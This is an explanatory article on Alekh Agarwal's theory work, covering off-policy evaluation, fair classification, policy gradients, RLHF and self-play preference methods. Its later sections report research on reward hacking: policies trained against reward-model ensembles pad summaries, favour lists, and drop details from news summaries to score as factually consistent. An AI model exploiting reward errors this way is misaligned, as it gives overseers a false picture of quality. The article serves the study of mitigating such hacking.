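# Alekh Agarwal on RLHF theory, preference optimization and reward hacking

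## Agarwal's career, his earlier theory and the basics of RLHF

Alekh Agarwal is a machine-learning theorist at Google who works mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives. Since late 2023 he has also written papers, nearly all with co-authors, on aligning language models, which means training them to behave as people want. These papers cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's comparisons of its outputs, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting errors in the reward.

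Agarwal earned his first degree at IIT Bombay and a PhD in electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley in 2012. According to IIT Bombay's profile of him, he then worked at Microsoft Research, where he led the Reinforcement Learning Research group, and moved to Google in 2021. His Google Research page lists him on the Learning Theory team, but it is undated and he may have changed teams since. He won a best paper award at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2015 and was its programme co-chair in 2022.

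Why he turned to alignment is a matter of inference. A brief web search found no talk, interview or post in which Agarwal discusses AI risk, safety or governance. The talks that did turn up are technical, like the 2020 tutorial on reinforcement learning theory that his co-author Krishnamurthy lists on the page *Akshay Krishnamurthy*. His publication record makes the move look like a short step, though. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Alekh Agarwal*, has his first alignment paper in December 2023 and at least seven more by April 2025, in between papers on his older subjects. RLHF is a reinforcement learning problem with an awkward reward. Nobody can write the reward down, so the trainer estimates it from a limited set of human judgments and then optimizes against the estimate. Agarwal had spent a decade on a closely related question, which is how far one can trust an estimate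 made from data that some other policy collected. (A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. In RLHF the policy is a language model and the actions are its responses.)

### Learning from logged decisions

Choosing which article to put at the top of a news site's page is an example of a contextual bandit problem. The site has some information about the visitor (the context), picks an article (the action) and records whether the visitor clicks (the reward). The problem is hard because the site can't observe whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different article. If it always shows sport to teenagers, it collects no evidence about whether they would read politics, however many visitors it has.

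Microsoft's Decision Service, which Agarwal, Bird and colleagues describe in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016), deals with this by randomizing some choices and recording the odds. Each log entry holds the context x, the action a, the reward r and the probability p with which the system chose that action. From N such entries an analyst can estimate how a quite different policy π would have done, without ever running it:

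estimated reward of π = (1/N) × sum of r/p over the entries where π would have chosen the logged action

An invented example shows what dividing by p achieves. Suppose 500 teenagers and 500 adults visit the site, and the current policy shows the politics article to each teenager with probability 0.1 and to each adult with probability 0.9. Of the 50 teenagers who see it, 1 clicks, and of the 450 adults who see it, 90 click. We want to estimate the click rate of a policy that shows the article to everybody. Dividing clicks by views gives 91/500, or 18.2%, which is much too high because adults click more often and are overrepresented among the viewers. Dividing each click by p instead counts the teenager's click as 1/0.1 = 10 clicks and each adult's click as 1/0.9, which gives 10 + 100 = 110 clicks per 1,000 visitors, or 11%. This is correct because 2% of teenagers and 20% of adults click, and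 the two groups are the same size.

The method is less reliable when the old policy rarely chose an action. In the example, one teenager's click carries a weight of ten, so a second click would have moved the estimate from 11% to 12%. If the old policy had never shown politics to teenagers, p would be zero and no reweighting could help. The paper's error bound reflects both problems. For K candidate policies evaluated on the same log, the error shrinks roughly like √(log K / (εN)), where ε is the smallest probability that the logging policy gave to any action. The error grows much faster as ε shrinks than it does as K increases. The very mild dependence on K is the method's great advantage over A/B testing, where each policy needs its own share of live traffic.

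The engineers built a loop of four steps around this estimator: explore, log, learn and deploy. The explore step picks an action, partly at random. The log step joins the action to its reward after a fixed wait, so that articles that attract quick clicks don't gain an unfair advantage. The learn step updates the policy on the joined data, and the deploy step sends the new policy back to the site to make the next choices. The engineers took the most care over logging, because faults there can make the performance predicted in training unreliable. On correct data from the news portal MSN, predicted performance was within 5% of performance in testing. The two differed by a factor of three in a simulation where the log recorded an editor's override as the algorithm's choice in 10% of cases, and by a factor of 8.7 in one where a trace of the chosen action leaked into the context.

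On the live MSN homepage, a standard A/B test compared the service with the order that human editors had chosen, which had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. Over two weeks, the service raised the click-through rate by more than 25% on the most prominent segment of the page, and by 5.3% on a second segment with about ten times the traffic. MSN made it the default for logged-in users in early 2016. Clicks are only a proxy for what a site wants from its readers, and a system that maximizes them could in principle drive readers away. Agarwal and colleagues report that sessions per user and session length held steady or improved, which is reassuring for this site, although both are also measures of engagement. According to a speaker's biography in Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2021), Agarwal's work led to the creation of an Azure cloud service, Personalizer.

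### Fairness constraints as a game

The second idea concerns how to make a learning system meet a requirement that its main objective ignores. For example, a lender may want a classifier that predicts who will repay a loan and also approves applicants of different races at the same rate. Approving them at the same rate is called demographic parity. An alternative, equalized odds, requires equal approval rates across races among applicants who would repay, and separately among those who would not.

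Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write any such requirement as a list of inequalities and attach a non-negative weight λ to each. The total to minimize becomes

L = classification error + sum over constraints of (λ × amount of violation)

They then treat this as a zero-sum game. One player picks a classifier to minimize L, and the other picks the weights to maximize L, subject to a fixed limit on their total. The second player does this by putting weight on whichever constraint the classifier violates most. If the current classifier approves too few applicants from one group, the weight on that constraint rises, rejecting members of the group adds more to L, and the next classifier approves more of them.

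The weight player uses exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each weight's share by a factor that grows exponentially with the violation. This is a no-regret algorithm, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The classifier player chooses the best classifier for the current weights, which any ordinary learning algorithm can compute once each training example has the right penalty.

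The individual rounds of this back-and-forth need not settle down, but their average does. The weight player has no regret, meaning that no fixed set of weights would have done better by more than a small amount ν against the classifiers that came up. No fixed classifier would have done better against the weights that came up either, because the classifier player always gave its best reply. So in the averaged play neither side can gain more than ν by switching, which is the definition of an approximate equilibrium. The number of rounds needed grows like 1/ν² and only logarithmically with the number of constraints. The result is a randomized classifier, which draws one of the classifiers from the run for each applicant and uses that. The next section's method for learning from preferences relies on the same kind of argument, with policies as the players.

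In tests on four data sets (US adult income, the COMPAS criminal recidivism data, law students' bar exam results and a Dutch census), the method generally matched or beat three earlier techniques in its trade-off between error and unfairness. Removing most of the disparity usually reduced accuracy only slightly, except on the Dutch census. One of the earlier techniques, which adjusts a finished classifier's outputs, reduced disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors. It also requires each person's race or sex when it makes a decision, whereas the new method requires that information only in training. The new method enforces whatever definition of fairness the user supplies but doesn't help choose one. The open-source library Fairlearn includes the method, and as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) explains, it can work with any standard learning algorithm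 that can fit data and make predictions.

### Policy gradients and the states a policy visits

A bandit problem ends after one action, whereas in full reinforcement learning an action also affects the state, meaning the situation in which the next action is chosen. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from following the policy from that state, with rewards discounted by a factor γ, just below 1, for each step of delay. The advantage of an action is how much the expected total reward rises if that action is taken now and the policy is followed afterwards, compared with following the policy throughout. If a policy chooses with equal probability between an action worth 6 and an action worth 2, the state has value 4 and the two actions have advantages of +2 and −2.

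A policy gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that increases its value. The gradient has a convenient form:

gradient of value = 1/(1−γ) × average of [advantage of a in s × gradient of log π(a|s)]

The average runs over the states s that the policy visits and the actions a that it takes there. The method makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. Its weakness is that a state the policy never reaches contributes nothing to the average.

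Such methods were popular for decades before anyone could say much about where they end up. Value is not a concave function of the parameters, so gradient ascent might in principle stop at a bad policy. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied several of the missing guarantees. Their cleanest result concerns natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. For a policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, the update reduces to

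new π(a|s) ∝ old π(a|s) × exp(η × advantage / (1−γ))

where η is the step size. This is the same multiplicative style of update that the weight player uses in the fairness game, applied in every state at once with advantages as the payoffs, and part of the proof likewise comes from the theory of regret. With a large enough step size, the method comes within ε of the best possible value after at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) steps. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 that is 2,000 steps, and the figure stays the same whether the problem has ten states or ten billion.

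This bound, which does not depend on the size of the problem, assumes that the algorithm knows the exact advantage of every action in every reachable state. A real system estimates advantages from the states it visits, so the difficulty depends on which states those are. The paper measures this difficulty with a mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often training starts from it. For ordinary gradient ascent, the bound on the number of steps grows with the square of this ratio.

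An example in the paper shows that some such dependence is unavoidable. In a corridor of H+2 states, the only reward is at the far end, and the policy picks the one forward action with probability below 1/4 in each state. It reaches the reward so rarely that its gradient is almost zero. For H = 600, the paper's bound puts the gradient below 10⁻⁷¹, while the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum. An optimizer that stops when the gradient is close to zero would therefore stop at this bad policy. Algorithms that explore deliberately can solve the corridor, so the failure is specific to methods that only follow the gradient. Starting training from a wide spread of states also avoids the problem.

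In large problems, the learner also has to fit a simplified model of the values, and the fit will be imperfect. The error bound of Agarwal and colleagues then has three parts. One shrinks with more training steps and another with more data. The third, which they call transfer error, is the error on the states a good policy would visit when the model is the best available fit to the states the current policy visits. More steps or data do not remove it. Transfer error seems to be the part of this earlier theory most closely related to reward hacking, since a reward model also has to be accurate on responses that differ from those it learned from.

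### The textbook

Much of this material is also in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*. It began as an October 2019 draft by Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade, and Wen Sun later joined as fourth author. The January 2022 version is still labelled a working draft. The first part covers the fundamentals, including how much data a learner needs. The second covers exploration, and the third covers policy optimization, from the corridor example to the trust-region methods that led to PPO, an algorithm now common in RLHF. The last part covers other topics, including learning by imitating an expert. According to IIT Bombay's profile, the book is a standard reference that many courses use.

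One of the book's opening examples is a conversational agent. The state is the transcript so far, the action is the next thing to say, and the reward is whether the conversation satisfied the other party. This describes a chatbot well, but the book's theory generally starts from a reward that the learner can observe, and for a chatbot somebody first has to produce that reward.

### The RLHF pipeline

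RLHF learns the reward from human comparisons. People find it hard to score essays consistently from one day to the next, but they can usually say which of two essays they prefer. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, the AI researcher Anca Dragan recalls work from 2015 and 2016 on learning a reward function from such comparisons, before the approach was called RLHF.

RLHF starts from a language model that already follows instructions reasonably well, called the reference policy π_ref. For each of many prompts x, the model writes two responses and a person marks the better one. These comparisons form a data set of preference pairs.

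Next comes an assumption about how preferences arise. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the data can't determine an absolute level of quality. The assumption is strong. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, and it cannot represent a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The next section covers what to do when preferences don't fit this model.

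A reward model is a neural network, usually another language model, that learns r from the pairs. Training adjusts it so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made; for each pair, the loss is −log P(preferred response beats the other). Once trained, it can score any response to any prompt, but training doesn't guarantee that the scores are reliable for responses quite unlike those that people compared.

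The last stage trains the policy π to maximize

average of r(x, y) over responses y from π − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. It uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which here is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and the new policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if the new policy ever produces a response that the reference policy never would. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy that maximizes the objective would put all its probability on whichever response the reward model scores highest, and with so many possible texts, that response may well score highest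 because of an error in the reward model.

For this objective the ideal policy has an exact formula:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose again that the reference policy is evenly split between two responses and that the reward model scores one of them 2.2 higher. The ideal policy chooses the higher-scoring response 90% of the time with β = 1 and nearly 99% of the time with β = 0.5. The formula is also a natural policy gradient update. If the prompt is treated as a single state and the whole response as a single action, one step of size 1/β from the reference policy gives exactly the ideal policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), discussed in the section on reward hacking, uses the same formula to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

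In practice nobody can compute the ideal policy directly, because making its probabilities add up to one requires a sum over every possible text. Trainers instead approach it with a policy gradient method such as PPO, which repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model. An alternative called best-of-n avoids the computation needed for training. It draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's parameters.

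## Learning from preferences without a reward model

Suppose a third of raters rank three responses a > b > c, another third rank them b > c > a, and the rest rank them c > a > b. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. Social choice theorists, who study how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, call this the Condorcet paradox. No reward function r can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a).

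A reward model trained on these raters' choices still ranks the responses, but the ranking depends on which pairs are in the data. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a data set that compares a with b and b with c, but never a with c. The best-fitting reward then ranks a first. If the missing pair is a and b instead, b comes first.

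*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024, with Agarwal as the last of five authors) does without the reward model. Its algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), learns directly from a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer.

### The Minimax Winner

Let P(x, y) be twice the probability that people prefer x to y, minus 1. It ranges from −1 (y always wins) to 1 (x always wins), with 0 for a tie. This defines a game in which one player picks x and scores P(x, y), while the other picks y and scores −P(x, y). When preferences form a cycle, any fixed choice loses to some other option, so a sensible player randomizes, as in rock-paper-scissors.

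The Minimax Winner is a distribution over options that no other option or distribution beats more than half the time. For the three groups of raters above, it picks each response with probability 1/3. A Minimax Winner always exists, even when no reward explains the preferences. If one option beats every other, the Minimax Winner picks that option, so it agrees with reward maximization when a reward does explain the preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that the Minimax Winner is the same rule as the "von Neumann winner" of earlier machine-learning work and the "maximal lotteries" that Fishburn studied in 1984.

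### One policy playing itself

The usual way to solve such a game is to run two no-regret algorithms against each other, much as in the fairness game of the previous section. With large neural networks, this kind of training is notoriously unstable, and both networks have to fit in memory.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the trainer needs only one player, because preferences are antisymmetric, meaning P(x, y) = −P(y, x). If both players start from the same distribution, any option has the same payoff for either of them. They also follow the same rule, so they move to the same new distribution. The argument repeats in every later round, so the second player is always a copy of the first.

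Here is one round of Hedge, with a step size of 1, on a cycle where a always beats b, b always beats c and c always beats a. Hedge uses the same multiplicative update as natural policy gradient. The last column gives the results rescaled to add up to one.

| Option | Old probability | Payoff against the current policy | Old probability × exp(payoff) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.553 | 0.54 |
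| b | 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.222 | 0.22 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.244 | 0.24 |

Option c gains the most in relative terms because the policy favours a, which c beats. If the rounds continue with the same step size, c becomes the most likely option in the third round and b in the eighth. The policy keeps moving around the cycle, and each step takes it slightly further from the even split it is supposed to find.

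The average of the successive policies behaves much better. A policy's payoff against itself is always zero, so its regret Reg(T) after T rounds is exactly what the best fixed rival would have won from it in total. Dividing by T gives that rival's winning margin against a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random. A no-regret algorithm drives this margin to zero. While the policy favours a, option c would win, and while it favours c, option b would win, but no fixed rival wins all the way round. (For Hedge, this requires a smaller step size in longer runs.)

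Swamy and colleagues state as a theorem that the average is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate Minimax Winner, where the 2 comes from adding both players' regrets. For a one-step problem with three options, their bound for Hedge falls to 0.1 after about 7,000 rounds, so no rival wins more than 52.5% of comparisons. With a million options, reaching the same bound takes about 88,000 rounds. These figures assume that the algorithm sees the exact payoff of every option in every round.

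The error normally shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. Swamy and colleagues show that when one option is clearly best, the error shrinks roughly like 1/T, so four times as many rounds cut it to about a quarter. But this faster bound grows in proportion to the number of options, so it is useless when the options are all possible texts. "Clearly best" is also a strong condition, because the winner must beat every other option by at least as much as any of the others beat each other. With Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1.2 and 0, the first option beats the second 69% of the time and the second beats the third 77% of the time, so the condition fails even though the rewards fully explain the preferences.

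### The practical algorithm and its tests

The practical version of SPO is a small addition to an ordinary reinforcement learning program. The current policy produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. The preference model compares this trajectory with a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100, and the average result becomes the new trajectory's reward. Standard algorithms such as PPO learn much better with a reward at every step, so SPO divides the reward equally among the trajectory's steps. This doesn't change which policies are best, because the total stays the same.

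The queue works because every trajectory is an attempt at the same task. A language model answers many different prompts, and responses to different prompts can't be usefully compared. The version of SPO for prompts therefore draws at least two responses to each prompt and scores each one against the others. A reward model can score a single response, so it doesn't require this extra sampling.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks and a small choice problem, but not on a language model. Their baseline was a reward model that they kept retraining on new comparisons, which is a stronger baseline than the usual fixed reward model.

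**Cyclic preferences.** With three options and three groups of raters in varying proportions, the Minimax Winner is known exactly. SPO's choices, averaged over 50 million training steps, matched it almost exactly, while the policy trained on a reward model typically picked a single option. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane, and each finishing position lost to positions slightly further round the circle. During training, the robot's finishing positions traced full circles, as the theory suggests they should on average.

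When preferences were noiseless, the trajectory with the higher true reward always won. This should favor methods that learn a reward model, but SPO learned about as fast as they did or faster.

**Noisy preferences.** When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the preferences at random, SPO did about as well as the reward model in some environments and noticeably worse in others. A reward model averages over many noisy comparisons as it learns, and SPO in this form has no equivalent. They suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap, but didn't test one.

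**Non-Markovian preferences.** The raters wanted as much reward as possible, provided that the last quarter of the trajectory earned no more than a set limit. SPO consistently learned to collect most of its reward early, while policies trained with a reward model often did not. That reward model was Markovian, meaning it scored each step from the current state and action alone. A model that scored whole trajectories could have represented the rule, so the result is evidence against Markovian reward models more than against rewards in general.

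### What the proofs leave out

The theorem covers the average policy, but the practical algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data. This hardly matters when one option is clearly best, since the later policies all settle on it. It matters a lot when preferences form a cycle, because each single policy may strongly favour one option, and which policy is "best" depends on the opponent. The experiments with cycles measured averages over training, so they support the theorem but provide little evidence about the policy a user would receive. Swamy and colleagues point out that the latest policy does converge under other no-regret algorithms, but they didn't use one in these tests.

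They also prove that RLHF and DPO can miss the Minimax Winner. Their proof is an example in which people prefer a to b 70% of the time and always prefer b to c and c to a. The reference policy is uniform, the data cover all pairs equally, and the trainer fits the reward only once. The Minimax Winner picks a and b with probability 5/12 each and c with probability 1/6.

Swamy and colleagues say the reward peaks at b, which they call the "Copeland Winner". In social choice theory, the Copeland winner is the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, but here each option wins exactly one. Their formula adds up the margins instead, which gives −0.6 for a, 0.6 for b and 0 for c. This is essentially a Borda score, so the name is wrong. The reward does peak at b, though, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to balanced data ranks options by their total margins.

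The proof then gives a and c the same reward, but the best fit gives rewards of about −0.42, 0.42 and 0. The conclusion still holds, because a policy trained on these rewards picks a least often, whatever the KL penalty, and so can't match the Minimax Winner. The theorem doesn't rule out matching it by repeatedly refitting the reward to the latest policy's outputs. Swamy and colleagues say this might reach the Minimax Winner on average, although training became unstable when they tried more frequent updates.

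The most important gap for safety is that SPO, although it removes the learned reward model, still relies on a learned preference model in most realistic uses. If that model favours long answers, self-play rewards the policy for writing longer answers than its earlier versions did. The control experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they computed preferences from a known rule. Swamy and colleagues list uncertainty in learned preference models as a topic for future research. In their two-sentence impact statement, they write that the work has many potential societal consequences, none of which they feel they must highlight.

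### Self-play for language models

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, independently arrived at the same game in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and added a KL penalty for both players. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. This makes the latest policy converge, so there is no need to store a mixture of old ones. The convergence guarantee applies to policies with a separate probability for every response, which a neural network only approximates.

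Munos and colleagues compared Nash-MD with an RLHF baseline on summarization, using the language model PaLM 2 as judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat the baseline in about 60% of comparisons. Pure self-play, the tested method most similar to SPO, won 49%. They warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, since the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, which was developed independently of the similarly named SPO and for language models from the start. Both methods approximate the Hedge update, but SPPO avoids PPO. It samples responses from the current model, estimates how often each one beats the others, and trains the model so that the change in each response's log probability is proportional to its win rate minus one half. A small preference model,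 PairRM, judged the responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, SPPO brought Llama-3-8B to a 38.8% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length, a gain of more than 11 points.

That gain depends on when training stops. In *RSPO* (2025), SPPO showed signs of overoptimization when run for five iterations, and penalizing departures from the reference policy improved the results significantly. The suggested explanation is that the penalty limits the damage from PairRM's errors. If so, the overoptimization is reward hacking with a preference model in place of a reward model.

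In November 2026, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues independently tested a third method, Direct Nash Optimization, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They credit Swamy and colleagues with the argument that the average of the method's successive policies converges. In practice, the method amounts to repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples, with a stronger model's answer added to each batch. Tsai and colleagues used it to raise Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. They acknowledge that each result is a single run, that GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, and that the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical procedure. Versions without the stronger model's answers scored 6 to 10 points lower, as did versions that changed other parts of the procedure, so at least some of the gain seems to come from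 the teacher and not from self-play.

### How cyclic real preferences are

The case for the Minimax Winner is strongest if cycles are common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with at least three raters, cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows. This is only limited evidence against reward models, because the proof assumes that each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing a response with probability proportional to its utility. The chance that a random person ranks x above y is then x's utility divided by the sum of x's and y's utilities, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward function therefore fits the preferences of the whole population perfectly, and the cycles arise because a small panel of raters is a noisy sample of that population.

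There is little data on cycles in human preferences. Chatbot Arena collects human votes comparing the answers of two language models. In these votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies trios of models whose results form a cycle, although one model outside these trios still beats all the others. The votes compare whole models rather than responses to a single prompt, and a cycle can appear by chance when there are few votes per pair.

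Language models acting as judges do produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) traces them partly to position bias, where the verdict depends on which answer comes first. A trainer would want to remove these cycles rather than satisfy them. Position bias also breaks the antisymmetry that SPO's single-player proof depends on, and *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that several preference models in current use don't guarantee antisymmetry. Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the verdicts restores antisymmetry.

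We can also measure the importance of cycles by how much accuracy a model gains from representing them. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) add a cyclic term to an ordinary reward difference. The resulting model was consistently but only slightly more accurate than a plain Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench 2, with a highlighted gain of 1.23% for a small Gemma model. On this evidence, cycles exist but probably account for only a small part of a reward model's errors.

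### Whether the Minimax Winner is the right target

Swamy and colleagues motivate SPO partly with an example in which two options each please half of the raters. A tiny error in the reward model can make the policy always choose one option, which leaves half of the people dissatisfied. The Minimax Winner doesn't solve this. In an exact tie, every policy is a Minimax Winner, including one that always picks the first option. If 51% of raters prefer the first option, the only Minimax Winner picks it every time. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, ties aside, the solution mixes responses only if no single response beats every other by majority. So the Minimax Winner protects minorities when majority preferences are cyclic, but otherwise it always picks the response that the majority prefers.

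A good argument for Nash learning doesn't depend on cyclic preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that each person has their own Bradley-Terry reward and ask how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. In the worst case, Nash learning falls short by a factor of about B/2, where B measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in reward, and no method can do better. RLHF and DPO fall short by a factor of at least about B, even without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, their factor can grow exponentially in B or have no limit, depending on how the trainer samples the comparison pairs.

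The best target also depends on how people use the model. If a user can choose from several answers, variety is valuable, and a policy that always gives the majority's favourite provides none. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that drawing repeatedly from the Nash policy doesn't achieve the best possible guarantee in that setting. If the user sees only one answer, randomness may be a drawback, because the same question can get a different answer each time.

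Pásztor and colleagues try to serve both kinds of user by having the players move in turn. A leader gives an answer, and a follower sees it and tries to give one people would prefer. Without a KL penalty, the leader gains nothing by randomizing. The follower can produce a series of alternatives for a user who wants them. In their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the leader did about as well as an approximate Nash policy, and the follower consistently beat both that policy and RLHF.

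## Reward hacking: what ensembles and reward distillation can prevent

Every reward model makes mistakes, and optimization tends to exploit them. One remedy is to train several reward models and trust a response only when they all score it highly. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this remedy. Agarwal was a core contributor.

### How far reward models agree

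Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5 language models from scratch with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each size. The pretraining seed sets the model's initial parameters and the sample of text it learns from. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, changing only the fine-tuning seed, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks. The policy's task is to summarize Reddit posts, continue a conversation as a helpful assistant, or summarize news articles. For news articles, the reward measures whether the article supports the summary.

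On held-out data the 25 models look interchangeable. At the largest size, they pick the Reddit summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them each choose the best of 16 new summaries, they make the same choice 57% of the time if they share a pretraining seed and 40% if they don't. (Chance agreement would be about 6%.)

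When one of these reward models picks the best of 64 summaries, its own average score is 2.21 higher than for a single sample. The gain is only 1.68 when models with a different pretraining seed score the same summaries, so about a quarter of the apparent gain is specific to the model that made the choice. Scoring with models that share its pretraining seed gives a gain of 1.96, which reveals only about half of that excess. The difference between 2.21 and 1.68 was about as large for the 770-million-parameter models and about half as large for the smallest ones.

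### Combining five reward models

An ensemble scores a response with five reward models and combines the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement among the models.

Most of these rules require the models' scores to share a common zero, which a Bradley-Terry model leaves arbitrary. Suppose that two models score response a at 1 and response b at −1, while a third does the reverse. The median is 1 for a and −1 for b, so a wins, in line with two of the three models. If we add 10 to all of the first model's scores and subtract 10 from the second's, the scores for a become 11, −9 and −1, and those for b become 9, −11 and 1. Now b has the higher median, because the third model's score is always in the middle. Similarly, the model with the lowest constant usually determines the minimum. The mean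 doesn't have this problem, because a constant shifts every response equally. The training loss therefore includes a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls each model's scores towards being centred on zero.

In best-of-64 selection on Reddit summaries, averaging the scores of five of the largest reward models, each with a different pretraining seed, produced summaries that beat the unaligned policy's on 90% of prompts. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for a single reward model. More cautious ways of combining scores did no better. Taking the minimum, for example, gave 88.3% for the pretraining ensemble. These win rates came from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it might share the smaller models' errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also ranked ensembles above single models.

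RLHF moves the policy much further than best-of-n does, so it is a harder test. The table gives the larger model's average score for Reddit summaries after RLHF with the smallest reward models. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| Strength of KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
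| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first and then hurts. The pretraining ensemble delays and reduces the decline, but the final policy is still much worse than the one before it. With the larger reward models, pretraining ensembles showed no such decline on this measure. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences can make a policy look better than it is.

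### Hacks that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that, on the assistant task, about half of the ensemble-trained policy's answers were lists, as were about half of the answers from three of the five policies trained on individual ensemble members. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and the rate was roughly the same for preferred and rejected responses, so raters showed no obvious preference for lists. Under the ensemble, Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and RLHF greatly amplified both preferences.

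News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the article, so leaving out details is an easy way to score well on factual consistency. This may also be why ensembles helped so little on that task.

The ensemble didn't prevent these hacks because its five models shared some of their errors. Each model's error on a response has a part common to all five and a part of its own. If the separate parts are independent, averaging the five models reduces their typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but leaves the shared part in full. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores doesn't remove the shared part either, because an error common to all five models doesn't change the standard deviation. Ensembles also tend to estimate uncertainty well near their training data but underestimate it further away, and RLHF moves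 the policy away from that data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest methods that account for a response's distance from the preference data, but they didn't test any.

Coste and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion earlier in 2023, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used synthetic preference labels, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones for the two tasks with preference data. Coste and colleagues also tracked reward and KL divergence during training, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained to rough convergence at each penalty strength, which gives a policy more time to find errors. Both groups found that ensembles help, but the list answers and long summaries are good evidence that ensembles don't help enough, at least when their members differ only in random seed.

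### How DPO can go wrong

DPO has no separate reward model, so there is nothing to put in an ensemble. It starts from the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, π ∝ π_ref × exp(r/β), and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

Any policy therefore has an implicit reward. The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the implicit reward gap between the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l is

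g = β × log{ [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] / [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] }

DPO trains the policy directly, using the same loss that trains a Bradley-Terry reward model, −log[1 / (1 + exp(−g))].

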